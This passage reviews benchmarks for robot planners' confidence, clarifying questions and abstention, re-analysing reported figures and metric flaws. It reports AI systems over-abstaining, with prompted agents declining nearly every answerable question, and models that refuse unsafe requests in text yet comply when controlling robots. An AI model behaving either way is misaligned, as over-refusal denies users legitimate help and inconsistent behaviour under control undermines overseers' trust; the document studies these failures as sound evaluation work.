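An earlier study, *Evaluating Uncertainty-based Failure Detection for Closed-Loop LLM Planners* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2024), examined confidence in a different judgement, whether the robot's last action had worked. In its system, KnowLoop, a vision-language model uses a camera image after each action to judge whether the robot has achieved its subgoal, such as opening a drawer. If the judgement is too uncertain, a person makes it instead.

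The researchers compared token probability, entropy and self-stated confidence using LLaVA. They collected 142 images, but the percentages in their results fit a set of 106. The table gives their results for two direct prompts. The selective score is the average accuracy as the most uncertain judgements are gradually removed, so an uninformative measure would score close to the initial accuracy.

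| Prompt | Accuracy | Selective score, token-based | Accuracy with stated confidence | Selective score, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the image with the expected state | 57.5% | 0.65 | 57.1% | 0.44 |
| Describe the spatial relations first | 66.0% | 0.68 | 59.0% | 0.50 |

The token-based measures were better than self-stated confidence, but they were barely informative with the second prompt. Probability and entropy have the same selective scores because they rank yes-or-no judgements identically. Self-stated confidence was worse than uninformative, and with the first prompt LLaVA gave a usable number less than half the time. This is good evidence against asking LLaVA for its confidence, but weak evidence about newer models, which at least return a number reliably.

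On a real robot arm, with people moving objects or blocking the arm, KnowLoop completed 70% to 80% of attempts at each of three tasks, while LLaVA without human help completed 10% to 50%. A person made 22% to 32% of KnowLoop's judgements. Zheng and colleagues did not test the same amount of help given at random moments, so the benefit of asking for help when the model is uncertain is unknown. In the drawer-opening task, the accuracy of the model's own judgements rose from 25.8% to 76%. Removing the 21.8% of judgements that were uncertain could have raised accuracy to at most 33%, even if all of them were wrong, so the two sets of runs must have differed in other ways.

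### Confidence in a movement

Vision-language-action models output movements rather than a written plan, and many choose each movement as a series of tokens. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) average the probabilities of the chosen tokens and test whether this average predicts success. They tested four models in LIBERO, a simulation whose instructions fully specify the task, like the one about the wine bottle, so most failures there come from the robot's limited abilities rather than from ambiguity about what the person wants.

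Confidence before the first movement was informative in several settings, but its calibration varied by model. With OpenVLA, calibration improved sharply until about halfway through the task, when the robot had seen more of the scene, and then levelled off or got worse. A robot can still be confident about its next movement after the task has become impossible to complete, for example because it has knocked the bottle over.

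Averaging the confidences from all the steps so far separated successes from failures better, but generally increased the ECE. Failed attempts had the lowest averages, but these were still far too high. A developer who only wants to choose which attempts to stop might prefer the average, but it would need correction before being used to tell users the chance of success.

ECE also has a margin of error. Zollo and Zemel divide 500 attempts into 12 bins. With that setup and a success rate of 80%, random variation alone would give a perfectly calibrated robot an ECE of about 0.05 by the simple formula.

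Instruction wording also affected confidence. A language model rephrased each instruction 20 times, and the resulting confidences were averaged, while the robot still followed the original instruction. This reduced OpenVLA's ECE by up to about 40%, so some of its apparent uncertainty came only from the choice of words.

Models that output continuous movements don't provide token probabilities, so *VLAConf* (2026) uses the network's internal features. It scores how well these features match successful demonstrations, then calibrates that score on task outcomes. Like CURE, it needs examples of success and failure.

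### What a question is worth

If a robot asks a question, researchers can measure how much the answer helps. Park and colleagues measured the increase in success on ambiguous commands after one question. They also computed an F1 score for asking only when needed:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the robot's questions that concern ambiguous commands, and recall is the share of ambiguous commands it asks about. F1 combines the two, so unlike the over-ask rate, it penalises missed questions as well as unnecessary ones. The table gives the results for the tabletop simulation.

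| Model | Inner Monologue, F1 | Inner Monologue, gain | CLAM, F1 | CLAM, gain | CLARA, F1 | CLARA, gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

CLARA is best on both measures with InstructGPT, and Inner Monologue is best on both with GPT-3.5. A robot that asked about every command, 108 clear and 60 ambiguous, would have an F1 of 0.53, and only those two results are higher. The other seven results therefore give little evidence that the robot could distinguish ambiguous commands from clear ones.

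Park and colleagues describe a trade-off between F1 and gain, since asking more questions can increase the gain but also lead to more unnecessary questions. This is clearest in the handover test. With GPT-3.5, CLARA asked ten questions, four of them unnecessary, and had an F1 of 0.75 and a gain of 0.33. With InstructGPT, it asked six, one of them unnecessary, and had an F1 of 0.83 and a gain of 0.28. Across all 18 commands, these gains are consistent with six extra successes for GPT-3.5 and five for InstructGPT, so the one additional success came with three more unnecessary questions. That may be worthwhile when the robot is handling a fragile object, but less so for a can of cola.

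The gain also depends on how well the robot does without asking. If it already guesses correctly on half of the ambiguous commands, asking can raise its success rate on them by at most 0.5, compared with 1 for a robot that always guesses wrong. The success rates before and after the question are therefore more useful than the difference alone.

### Half the tasks left incomplete

Matsnev tested clarifying questions with newer models in ALFWorld-Clarification, where the command in about half of the tasks leaves out either the object or its destination, as in "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asks, the simulation reveals the full goal and the task continues. With the baseline prompt, the agent gives one confidence score per step. The new prompt adds a score for how incomplete the command is and an instruction to ask if that score is at least 0.5.

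| Model | F1, one confidence | F1, separate score | Success, one confidence | Success, separate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.367 | 0.638 | 36.2% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 0.771 | 0.722 | 54.0% | 22.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.087 | 0.667 | 64.7% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.433 | 0.639 | 23.9% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.299 | 0.722 | 27.1% | 28.4% |

The separate score raised the average F1 from 0.39 to 0.68, only slightly above the roughly 0.67 that asking about every task would have achieved. Models with similar F1 scores can also behave very differently. When GPT-5.1 asked, it was right to do so 94% of the time, but it asked about only 48% of the incomplete tasks. DeepSeek asked about 93% of the incomplete tasks, but also about most of the complete ones.

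A higher F1 didn't reliably lead to a higher success rate. With the second prompt, GLM-4.7 asked about 61% of the incomplete tasks, up from almost none with the first, but its success rate rose by only four percentage points. The figures are consistent with 51 attempts with the first prompt and 45 with the second, not the planned 100, so even that increase could be due to chance. DeepSeek's success rate fell by more than half, although its F1 hardly changed. Matsnev suggests that the extra instructions divert reasoning from the task itself.

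The simulated user makes a question more useful than it would be in a home, because the agent gets the complete, correct goal however badly it words the question. A person might misunderstand, answer only part of the question or not know the answer. *Asking Before Acting* (2023), which built an earlier ambiguous version of ALFWorld, did test its simulated human's accuracy, with 40 questions across eight scenes. Its tasks also allow an agent to try each possible object until it finds the right one. Success is then weak evidence about whether the agent should have asked, and a real person might object to the robot moving one wrong object after another.

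### Shorter instructions for the same task

Removing a detail doesn't always make a command ambiguous. In *VAGUEBENCH*, Qu, Fu and colleagues (2026) shortened 1,303 household instructions by removing details they considered unnecessary, so "heat up the bread with the microwave" became "heat the bread". Three annotators had to agree that each short version kept the core meaning and was still unambiguous in its scene. Both versions are clear by that standard, so a capable robot should do equally well on them.

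The table gives the success rates in the AI2-THOR household simulator and the share of empty plans, in which the planner proposes no action. ProgPrompt organises a planner's work as a program, and ReAct organises it as alternating reasoning and action.

| Planner | Success, full | Success, short | Empty plans, full | Empty plans, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 43.5% | 28.4% | 10.7% | 18.0% |
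| Qwen2-VL-72B | 35.4% | 29.9% | 15.4% | 21.6% |
| InternVL-3-78B | 38.5% | 31.6% | 33.5% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4o | 49.1% | 39.5% | 10.3% | 18.9% |
| ProgPrompt | 40.8% | 35.2% | 4.5% | 9.7% |
| ReAct | 31.0% | 25.9% | 0% | 0% |

Success fell by an average of eight percentage points, about a fifth of its original level. In four of the six rows, the increase in empty plans is about as large as the fall in success, so many of the extra failures may be cases where the robot did nothing. Doing nothing is safer than doing the wrong thing, but the robot neither completes the task nor asks the person a question.

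How much success fell depended on the type of detail removed. Removing the source of an object ("from the fridge") reduced success from 61.9% to 47.7%, while replacing specific actions with general ones reduced it from 36.8% to 14.7%. Removing references to earlier events caused the largest fall, 25 percentage points, but the percentages are consistent with a group of only 20 pairs.

Some shortened instructions may not mean quite the same thing as the originals. "Put the cup back into the fridge" became "put the cup back", which is clear only if the robot knows where the cup came from. Qu and colleagues also write that looser wording about location allows more solutions. If the simulator still accepts only the original location, it counts some reasonable actions as failures, much as in KnowNo's spatial setting.

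Researchers have interpreted a comparison of three Qwen2.5-VL models as evidence that larger models depend more on extra detail. Without that detail, task completion fell by a relative 4% for the smallest model and 35% for the largest. But the smallest model completed only 1.9% of the tasks even with full instructions, so its completion rate had very little room to fall.

The effect also appeared on a real robot arm, where success over 270 runs with simpler tasks fell from 77.8% with full instructions to 45.9% with short ones. In the simulator, prompting Qwen2.5-VL-72B to focus on the goal and ignore unnecessary context reduced the relative drop in success from 35% to 11%, but success with full instructions also fell, from 43.5% to 40.0%.

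Running CURE and stated confidence on these pairs could also show whether each score follows the labels or predicts task outcomes. Both versions are labeled clear, so a score that follows the labels should be low for both. If the missing words make the robot more likely to fail, a score that predicts outcomes should be higher for the short version.

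## Abstention tests with images of real scenes

A planner that gets a camera image instead of an object list has to identify the objects itself, and it may plan to use a bowl that isn't there. RoboAbstention, which Yeke and colleagues released in May 2026, tests whether vision-language models abstain when the image doesn't support a command. It has 6,069 commands in eight categories for 1,250 images. The right response to every command is to abstain, either by asking a question or declining.

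| Category | Example | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| Missing object | "Give me the rubber duck", with no duck in view | 1,250 |
| Ambiguous object | "Move the wooden block to the edge of the table", with several blocks | 420 |
| Underspecified intent | "Move that over there", with no clue to what or where | 1,246 |
| Subjective intent | "Hand me my favorite drink", with several drinks | 242 |
| Physical infeasibility | "Put the keyboard inside the cup" | 50 |
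| Missing capability | "Does the orange smell bad?" | 1,067 |
| Contradiction | "Give me the red wooden block without touching it" | 837 |
| False premise | "Turn off the monitor", when it is already off | 957 |

About 31% of the commands are ambiguous in the sense used for the text-based tests, and the robot should decline most of the others. RoboAbstention gives the same score for asking and declining, which Derner identifies as a weakness in recent abstention testing. For example, a robot that responds to the request for a duck by asking which duck the person wants gets full credit.

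### From an image to a command

The images are 250 still frames from each of five datasets (DROID, Robo2VLM, RoboVQA, BridgeV2 and EgoThink). In the first of three phases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 describes each image in a fixed format that covers the objects and their colours, sizes, locations and states, such as "open" or "on". It also lists everyday objects that are absent from the scene and would be surprising there.

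In the second phase, a program applies fixed rules to the description. Two red bowls make "the red bowl" ambiguous, a lamp that is already on allows a false premise, and an object and a container too small to hold it form a physically infeasible pair. In the third phase, the program fills in 171 sentence templates with these objects, and the researchers keep one command per category for each image.

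Anyone can trace a label back to an entry in the description, but an error in that entry makes the label wrong. If Claude records a lamp as on when it is off, "turn on the lamp" counts as a false premise, although the robot should obey. A single view can also mislead any model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Seeing Isn't Knowing* that one object can hide another and that perspective can distort the visible geometry. Yeke and colleagues acknowledge that such errors carry through to the labels but give no error rate for the descriptions.

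The missing objects are surprising ones, so their absence is probably easier to detect in this test than in a home, where a person is more likely to ask for a mug that someone has moved. Some of the ambiguous commands may not require abstention. If two red bowls look the same, most people would accept either, so by AmbiK's definition the robot should pick one up.

Only 50 commands test physical infeasibility, including 29 from RoboVQA and none from DROID. All 50 come from five templates and one rule about size, so they cover very little of what can make a task physically impossible.

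### Abstention rates

The planner's prompt describes a robot that can see the scene through the image, handle objects and move around locally. The planner is asked what the robot would do to complete the task, but is not told that the robot may decline. The table gives the percentage of commands on which each model abstained.

| Category | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen 3.5 27B | All six |
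|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing object | 75.2 | 59.4 | 47.7 | 31.7 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 41.3 |
| Ambiguous object | 6.0 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Underspecified intent | 20.5 | 23.7 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 19.3 | 1.8 | 12.0 |
| Subjective intent | 31.8 | 30.6 | 5.0 | 60.3 | 16.9 | 5.4 | 25.0 |
| Physical infeasibility | 26.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 9.3 |
| Missing capability | 44.8 | 17.9 | 7.2 | 19.6 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 17.9 |
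| Contradiction | 36.3 | 26.5 | 28.6 | 16.6 | 29.0 | 5.4 | 23.7 |
| False premise | 28.5 | 7.2 | 15.5 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 7.6 | 11.6 |
| All commands | 39.0 | 26.4 | 18.8 | 16.5 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 20.5 |

GPT-5.4 went ahead on all 420 commands with an ambiguous object. Some of those choices may have been harmless, but it also went ahead on nine out of ten requests for an object that wasn't there. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for robots, abstained less often overall than the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash. But it did best on subjective requests, so the overall rate alone would be a poor guide for choosing a model.

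Model size made little difference within the GPT-5.4 family, where the smaller Mini and Nano models abstained on 14.2% and 12.5% of commands. GPT-5.4 Mini abstained less at medium and high reasoning effort (11.6% and 9.8%) than without reasoning (14.2%) or at low effort (14.8%).

Nearly all of the drop in abstentions from no reasoning to high effort came from two categories. Abstentions fell from 159 to 57 for missing objects and from 221 to 63 for underspecified intent, but hardly changed for contradictions and missing capabilities. The extra reasoning may have helped the model justify choosing a target. *AbstentionBench*, a similar test without images or robots, also reports that reasoning makes models worse at abstaining when they should.

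To find out why GPT-5.4 went ahead instead of abstaining, Yeke and colleagues had GPT-5.4 Mini describe each failure and sort the descriptions into groups, adding a group when none fitted. In the largest group (964 cases), GPT-5.4 picked one plausible target without asking. In 702 cases it treated a doubtful object as visually confirmed, and in 430 it invented an object, such as a red card beside a box.

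The group sizes are rough because some groups overlap. Three of them, totaling 379 cases, all describe physical or sensory checks that the robot supposedly can't make, such as squeezing an object to see if it is soft. Some of the failures are also debatable. Many grippers can measure force, and the benchmark's rules treat even proprioception (the robot's sense of its own joint positions) as a missing capability, though robot arms normally have it. In another 137 cases, GPT-5.4 got around a ban on contact by indirect means, such as pushing a cup with a cloth, which arguably does what the person asked.

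### Judging a plan to look first

In 287 cases, GPT-5.4 proposed searching for something and then continuing with the task, such as scanning the desk for a missing note and picking it up. Yeke and colleagues count this as a failure. Yet the prompt allows the robot to move around, and a person who wants a note would probably like the robot to look behind the monitor before giving up. The plan is a mistake only if the robot would take some other piece of paper when the search fails, which a written plan usually doesn't show.

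GPT-5.4 Mini classifies each answer as abstaining or not. Under its instructions, a robot that doesn't see a mug and "would first scan the area to locate it" has abstained, while one that would first check a cup's temperature and then pick it up if cool has acted. Both robots start by gathering information, so the classification can depend on whether the answer mentions the next step.

An answer that openly proposes a different action also counts as abstaining, although Yeke and colleagues define abstention as withholding execution. A robot that can't find the duck and offers to fetch a toy boat instead could therefore pass.

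The judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, applies its rules consistently. Four people labelled 200 answers, agreed unanimously on 180 and settled the rest by discussion, which gave 53 abstentions. GPT-5.4 Mini disagreed with the final labels on only five answers. It missed two abstentions and wrongly counted three other answers as abstentions. Its F1 is 0.953, as in the paper's table, and the 0.944 given as F1 in the text is its precision. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found all 53 abstentions but wrongly added 12 more, so using it as the judge would have raised the abstention rate on this sample from 27% to 32.5%.

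GPT-5.4 Mini was a good judge, but it wrongly counted 2% of the actions in the sample as abstentions. The six models' combined abstention rate on ambiguous objects was only 2.6%, so some of those abstentions may be judging errors.

RoboAbstention scores only what a model writes, and a model may behave differently when it controls a robot. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) provides evidence of this for unsafe commands, using some newer models. In text, the models refused 73% of requests from an ordinary user and 84% when the prompt described a robot. When they controlled a simulated robot, they refused only 18% to 25%, depending on the type of control. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 76% and 100% of the requests in text, but none in 201 trials on a real robot. The gap may not be the same for unclear commands, but a cautious written answer is weak evidence that the robot would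 have stopped.

### Prompts that encourage abstention

Yeke and colleagues tried three longer prompts on 1,000 of the commands. One adds a policy that lists reasons to abstain, another adds worked examples, and the third adds both. The table gives the abstention rates.

| Prompt | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| Policy | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| Examples | 90.5% | 76.0% |
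| Policy and examples | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The policy's reasons match the benchmark's categories almost one for one, and some of the examples are close to the test commands. For instance, a person asks for a favourite snack in one example and a favourite drink in the test. The prompt with examples also includes a general statement that the model may abstain, so the prompt's effect doesn't come from the examples alone.

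These rates could mean that the models recognise most of the problems when given guidance on what to look for, or that they have become more likely to decline commands in general. RoboAbstention can't distinguish between these explanations, because a robot that declined every command would score 100%.

Only one of the nine examples in the prompt has a command that the robot should carry out, which is to pick up a blue sponge. Yeke and colleagues report no test on such commands in the paper or its appendices, and their project page describes all 6,069 pairs as "abstention-worthy".

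Suppose a household gives a robot 100 commands, 80 clear and 20 unclear, and the robot abstains on 18 of the unclear ones. Its abstention rate on unclear commands is 90% whether it also abstains on four of the clear commands or on 60. The owner would notice the difference, and Derner cites a user study in which people preferred a robot that tries something to one that refuses.

An abstention test also needs executable commands, so that per-class recall can reveal a robot that always declines. *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark for Ambiguity- and Infeasibility-Aware Instruction-to-Plan Grounding* (2026) pairs photographs with a mix of plain, ambiguous and infeasible instructions. However, only 23 instructions are ambiguous and 13 infeasible, and the validation set of 39 has no ambiguous ones.

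*AgentAbstain* (2026) has a stricter solution for software agents. It pairs each task the agent should carry out with a slightly changed version on which it should abstain. The agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both correctly, so an agent that always abstains scores zero.

### Unanswerable questions about scanned rooms

AbstainEQA, an earlier benchmark, shows how much including answerable questions can affect an evaluation. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses it to test embodied question answering, in which a robot answers questions about a building from what its camera has seen. The benchmark combines 1,636 questions on which the robot should abstain with 1,636 answerable ones from an existing dataset, OpenEQA. The scenes are scans and videos of real indoor spaces.

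The unanswerable questions fall into five types. Some require the robot to open or move something, some could refer to several objects, and some depend on taste. Others ask for information that the video lacks, such as who put a vase on the table, or assume something false, such as a teddy bear on an empty bed. Such questions seem common. After watching videos, 50 people asked a total of 500 questions, and 32.4% of the questions lacked the information needed for an answer.

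Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best recall of the six models, abstaining on 42.8% of the unanswerable questions, while people abstained on 91.2%. The gap between people and models was widest for questions that could refer to several objects. People abstained on 88.6% of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 4.4%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best model on these questions, on 10.6%. The six models are older than most of those in RoboAbstention, but the same weakness appears in both benchmarks.

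The judge's rules may explain part of the gap in recall. GPT-4o decides whether each answer is an abstention, and an answer that gives several possibilities doesn't count. For example, if someone asks what is on the white cabinet and there are two, a robot that says what is on each has been helpful, but its answer is marked wrong. GPT-4o also missed 15% of the abstentions that people had labelled. If it missed the same share of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, Gemini's true recall would be about 50%, still far below the human figure.

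Wu and colleagues tried two prompts that encourage abstention, a short reminder and a detailed list of reasons. One agent they tested, HM-EQA, explores a building before it answers. It received 184 questions of each kind, and its published percentages correspond to the following counts.

| Prompt | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 50 of 184 | 38 of 184 | 0.37 |
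| Short reminder | 150 of 184 | 119 of 184 | 0.66 |
| Detailed list | 183 of 184 | 184 of 184 | 0.66 |

With the detailed list, the agent answered one question out of 368, and that question was unanswerable. On a benchmark like RoboAbstention, which has no answerable questions, it would have scored 99.5%. F1 is also a poor indicator of this excessive abstention, since an agent that declined every question would still score 0.67. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini are different models and may have responded more sensibly to their prompts, but the RoboAbstention results don't rule out the same behaviour.

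The short reminder had a similar effect on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answers from a finished video. Its recall rose from 28.6% to 75.9%, but so did the share of answerable questions it declined to answer, from about 9% to 58%. Its overall accuracy went from about 60% to 59%.

*Semantic Flip* (2026) finds the same trade-off with a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, on 380 AbstainEQA questions, half of them answerable. With a detailed prompt, the model declined 95% of the unanswerable questions but also 87% of the answerable ones. With an added instruction to think step by step, it declined only 20% of the unanswerable questions and 7% of the answerable ones. Reasoning again made the model answer more often, but did not make it much better at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions.

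The paper's own method trains a small classifier on the internal features of a 7-billion-parameter model. It creates unanswerable training examples by rewriting a question or by erasing the object in question from the video. The resulting system declined 82% of the unanswerable questions and 48% of the answerable ones. This is a better balance, but declining nearly half of the answerable questions still makes a robot not very useful.

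Training on AbstainEQA itself gives higher scores, but most of its labels can be predicted from the wording alone. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right about whether to abstain 86.5% of the time. Its accuracy was the same when Wu and colleagues trained it on text alone, and 85.9% when they gave it random images. A simple classifier based on word frequencies also reached 85.9%. BERT could similarly predict SaGC's labels from the text. The fine-tuned Qwen model gave the same response about a monitor's brand whether or not the logo was visible.

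AbstainEQA also measures how unanswerable questions affect navigation. An agent called 3D-Mem reached the target object for 77% of the answerable questions and 61% of the unanswerable ones, and it processed 43% more camera frames for the unanswerable ones. Wu and colleagues interpret this as inefficient exploration. The extra frames support that interpretation, but the lower success rate is harder to interpret. The target is still the object from the original, clear question, so a robot that stopped early to ask which pillow the person meant would count as unsuccessful.

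### Searching before answering "not found"

A single image or a finished video cannot show whether a robot would have found the object by looking in another corner. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the search part of the test. The paper cites a memory experiment in which people misplaced an object about once in seven trials, so some requests to a robot will probably be for things that are in another room.

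VLN-NF uses Matterport3D scans of real buildings and pairs each instruction with a version that names an object missing from the target room. For example, one original instruction sends the robot to the laundry room to turn off an exhaust fan. GPT-3.5 replaces the fan with a stool, and an object detector checks every view of the room to confirm that there is no stool. Both instructions have the same starting point and target room, and the robot must reach the room, search it and answer FOUND or NOT-FOUND. People checked 5% of the pairs and found errors in fewer than 2%. The main test has 718 pairs, in buildings that the training data doesn't include.

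The main metric, REV-SPL (Reach–Explore–Verify SPL), adapts SPL, a standard navigation score that combines success with path length:

REV-SPL = (1/N) Σ R · D · C · [ℓ / max(p, ℓ)] · min(1, p/ℓ)

For each of the N instructions, R is 1 if the robot reaches the room and 0 otherwise, and D is 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. C is the share of the room's objects that the robot has seen, p is the distance it explores inside the room, and ℓ is the length of a reference search.

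Suppose the reference search is 8 metres long. A robot that explores 4 metres, sees three quarters of the objects and correctly answers NOT-FOUND scores 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.375. If it explores 16 metres and sees all the objects before giving the same answer, it scores 0.5. The score is therefore lower when the robot stops too early or travels too far.

This makes sense when the object is missing, but the printed formula applies to every instruction. A robot that sees the exhaust fan from the doorway and stops there has explored 0 metres, so it scores zero even though it did what the person wanted. REV-SPL is best read alongside the simpler success rates.

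| System | Objects seen | Reached the room | Reached it and answered correctly | REV-SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUET | 69.5% | 53.8% | 33.8% | 4.2% |
| NavGPT | 59.1% | 8.2% | 5.4% | 1.0% |
| MapGPT | 63.3% | 30.0% | 14.0% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.9% | 39.4% | 22.0% | 1.5% |
| ROAM with GPT-3.5 | 82.1% | 58.6% | 37.6% | 6.1% |
| ROAM with GPT-4o | 82.8% | 62.6% | 41.4% | 5.6% |

DUET is a trained navigation network, and the next three systems rely on general-purpose models. ROAM, which Su and colleagues propose, uses a trained navigator to reach the room and a language model to search it. With GPT-4o, it answered correctly more often than with GPT-3.5 but had a lower REV-SPL, because it explored more than twice as far and saw hardly any more objects. The GPT-4o version is better for someone who mainly wants a correct answer.

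Much of ROAM's advantage comes from reaching the right room. Among attempts that reached it, ROAM answered correctly 64% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 66% with GPT-4o, compared with 63% for DUET and 47% for MapGPT. Half the instructions name a missing object, so a robot that always answered NOT-FOUND would be right about half the time.

Such a robot would also score well on REV-SPL. If it reached every room, followed the reference search and saw all the objects, it would score 50%, far above ROAM's 6.1%, without finding anything. Because the instructions come in pairs, a paired score like AgentAbstain's would remove this credit.

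Su and colleagues don't report how often each system answered NOT-FOUND when the object was there, but they do classify the causes of these errors for ROAM with GPT-3.5. The robot hadn't reached the right room in 55.7% of these cases. Another 31.0% came from uncertain object recognition, and 13.3% from how the robot searched.

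## Execution tests that pair valid and invalid commands

A navigation robot in VLN-NF can answer NOT-FOUND, so Su and colleagues can tell when it has given up on an object. Most vision-language-action models output only movements, so it is hard to tell whether they declined a command or tried and failed. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed a bottle of salad dressing from a simulated scene, and the robot arm still reached for where the bottle usually stood. Success rate alone can't distinguish this robot from one that never moved, because both would score zero.

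ICBench, an early test of invalid commands, relies on success rates. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration*, took 30 tasks from the LIBERO simulator and changed a few words in each command so that it no longer fitted the scene. "Pick up the black bowl" became "pick up the white bowl", for example, with no white bowl present. Other changes gave the destination a false colour, altered both colours, or replaced "on" with "under". Their Linguistic Grounding Score is

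LGS = success rate with the valid command − completion rate of the same task with the contradictory command

A robot that ignores the change scores about zero. Three models (π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT) scored below 10 percentage points in 33 of 36 comparisons, so they nearly always did the original task.

The score counts every failure as a response to the words. Zhang and colleagues also propose a fix that shifts the model's attention towards the instruction. On LIBERO's Goal tasks, it cut π0's completion rate under contradictory commands from 76–90% to 36–46%, while success with valid commands hardly changed. This effect is selective, but it doesn't show that the robot declined the contradictory commands. On a real arm, the fix led to hovering and empty grasps. The researchers count both as correct detection of the contradiction, although an empty grasp looks more like a failed attempt to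 carry out the command.

### Pairs of runs in ConflictVLA-Bench

Hou and colleagues released ConflictVLA-Bench in September 2026 to separate the two kinds of failure. Its 1,413 conflict cases fall into four families, and each case makes a LIBERO task invalid without changing the scene. The commands in the table are illustrations, not items from the benchmark.

| Family | What is wrong | Invalid version of "put the wine bottle on the rack" |
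|---|---|---|
| Instruction-internal | The demands exclude each other | "Put the wine bottle on the rack and leave it where it is" |
| Object grounding | The scene lacks an object | "Put the milk carton on the rack" |
| Spatial relation | The command assumes a false location | "Take the wine bottle out of the drawer and put it on the rack", with the bottle on the table |
| Physical feasibility | The objects don't allow the action | "Put the rack inside the wine bottle" |

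Within each family, a command can involve one or more steps and one or more faults. The researchers inspected every case by hand and removed those that turned out to be valid, such as a command about a supposedly missing object that was in the scene.

Each model attempts every conflict case from five starting states, with and without an added prompt to check the command's premises, which makes 14,130 conflict runs. It also attempts the 40 valid tasks under the same conditions, which makes 400 valid runs. The evaluation then pairs each conflict run with the valid run that shares its task, starting state and prompt. AmbiK pairs commands similarly, but only as text.

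For N pairs, let v be 1 if the valid run succeeds and c be 1 if the conflict run completes the original goal. Otherwise each is 0. The outcome measures are

valid success = Σv / N

original-goal completion = Σc / N

qualified failure rate = Σv(1 − c) / Σv

The last formula uses only *capability-qualified* pairs, in which the model completed the valid command. If the model can't put the bottle on the rack when given the valid command, its failure on the invalid one isn't evidence of how it handles the false premise.

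### Measuring whether the arm still tried

Three process measures compare the movements in a pair. *Target approach* measures how much closer the robot's hand gets to the original object:

target approach = min(1, A_conflict / A_valid)

Here A is the hand's starting distance from the object minus its smallest distance during the run, or zero if it never gets closer.

*Trajectory similarity* compares the paths:

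similarity = exp(−D / (σL))

Dynamic time warping, a standard procedure, first matches points on the two paths so that a difference in speed matters less. D is the total distance between matched points, L is the number of matches and σ is 10 cm. Hou and colleagues compute this for the whole run and for the first 20 actions.

*Action suppression* measures how much smaller the movements become:

action suppression = max(0, 1 − I_conflict / I_valid)

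The quantity I is the average size of the movement commands, after scaling each direction and rotation by its typical size in the valid run. It excludes the command that opens or closes the gripper.

Suppose the hand starts 30 cm from the wine bottle. In the valid run, it gets within 2 cm and the robot puts the bottle on the rack. When the command asks for a milk carton that isn't there, the hand gets within 9 cm of the bottle, which stays on the table. The hand moved 21 cm closer to the bottle, compared with 28 cm in the valid run, so target approach is 21/28, or 0.75. If matched points on the two paths are 4 cm apart on average, the similarity is 0.67. If they are 1 cm apart during the first 20 actions, the early similarity is 0.90. If the average movement size falls from 2.0 to 1.8, action suppression is 0.10. The robot didn't decline the invalid command, even though it failed to move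 the bottle.

This is an example of Failed Persistence, although Hou and colleagues use the term for a model that often fails this way and set no cut-off for labelling a single run.

### Results for eight models

The table gives the results without the premise-checking prompt, in percent. The last four columns cover only qualified failures.

| Model | Valid success | Original goal under conflict | Qualified failure rate | Target approach | Early similarity | Full similarity | Action suppression |
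|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 78.7 | 22.5 | 76.7 | 68.7 | 76.1 | 39.8 | 37.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.3 | 71.1 | 28.7 | 64.0 | 69.4 | 33.0 | 19.3 |
| π0 | 93.1 | 57.6 | 41.6 | 68.8 | 74.0 | 34.9 | 13.3 |
| π0-FAST | 83.4 | 44.8 | 50.2 | 74.1 | 84.5 | 38.7 | 17.8 |
| π0.5 | 94.5 | 77.2 | 23.0 | 58.6 | 65.3 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1 | 63.2 | 34.9 | 67.7 | 75.0 | 35.4 | 19.9 |
| VLA-JEPA | 99.0 | 69.1 | 30.5 | 67.4 | 73.4 | 34.3 | 32.0 |
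| UniVLA | 84.1 | 59.5 | 34.5 | 70.2 | 80.6 | 40.6 | 20.1 |

OpenVLA completed the original goal in only 22.5% of conflict runs, but when it failed, the robot's hand still covered 69% of the usual approach to the original object. The low completion rate is therefore weak evidence that OpenVLA was the most careful model.

Early similarity is above 65% for every model, but this is weaker evidence of trying than it appears. If the hand moves steadily for 8 cm during the first 20 actions of the valid run, a motionless hand would be 4 cm away on average and would have a similarity of at least 0.67. Hou and colleagues don't report what a motionless arm would score on their tasks, so the early similarities are hard to interpret.

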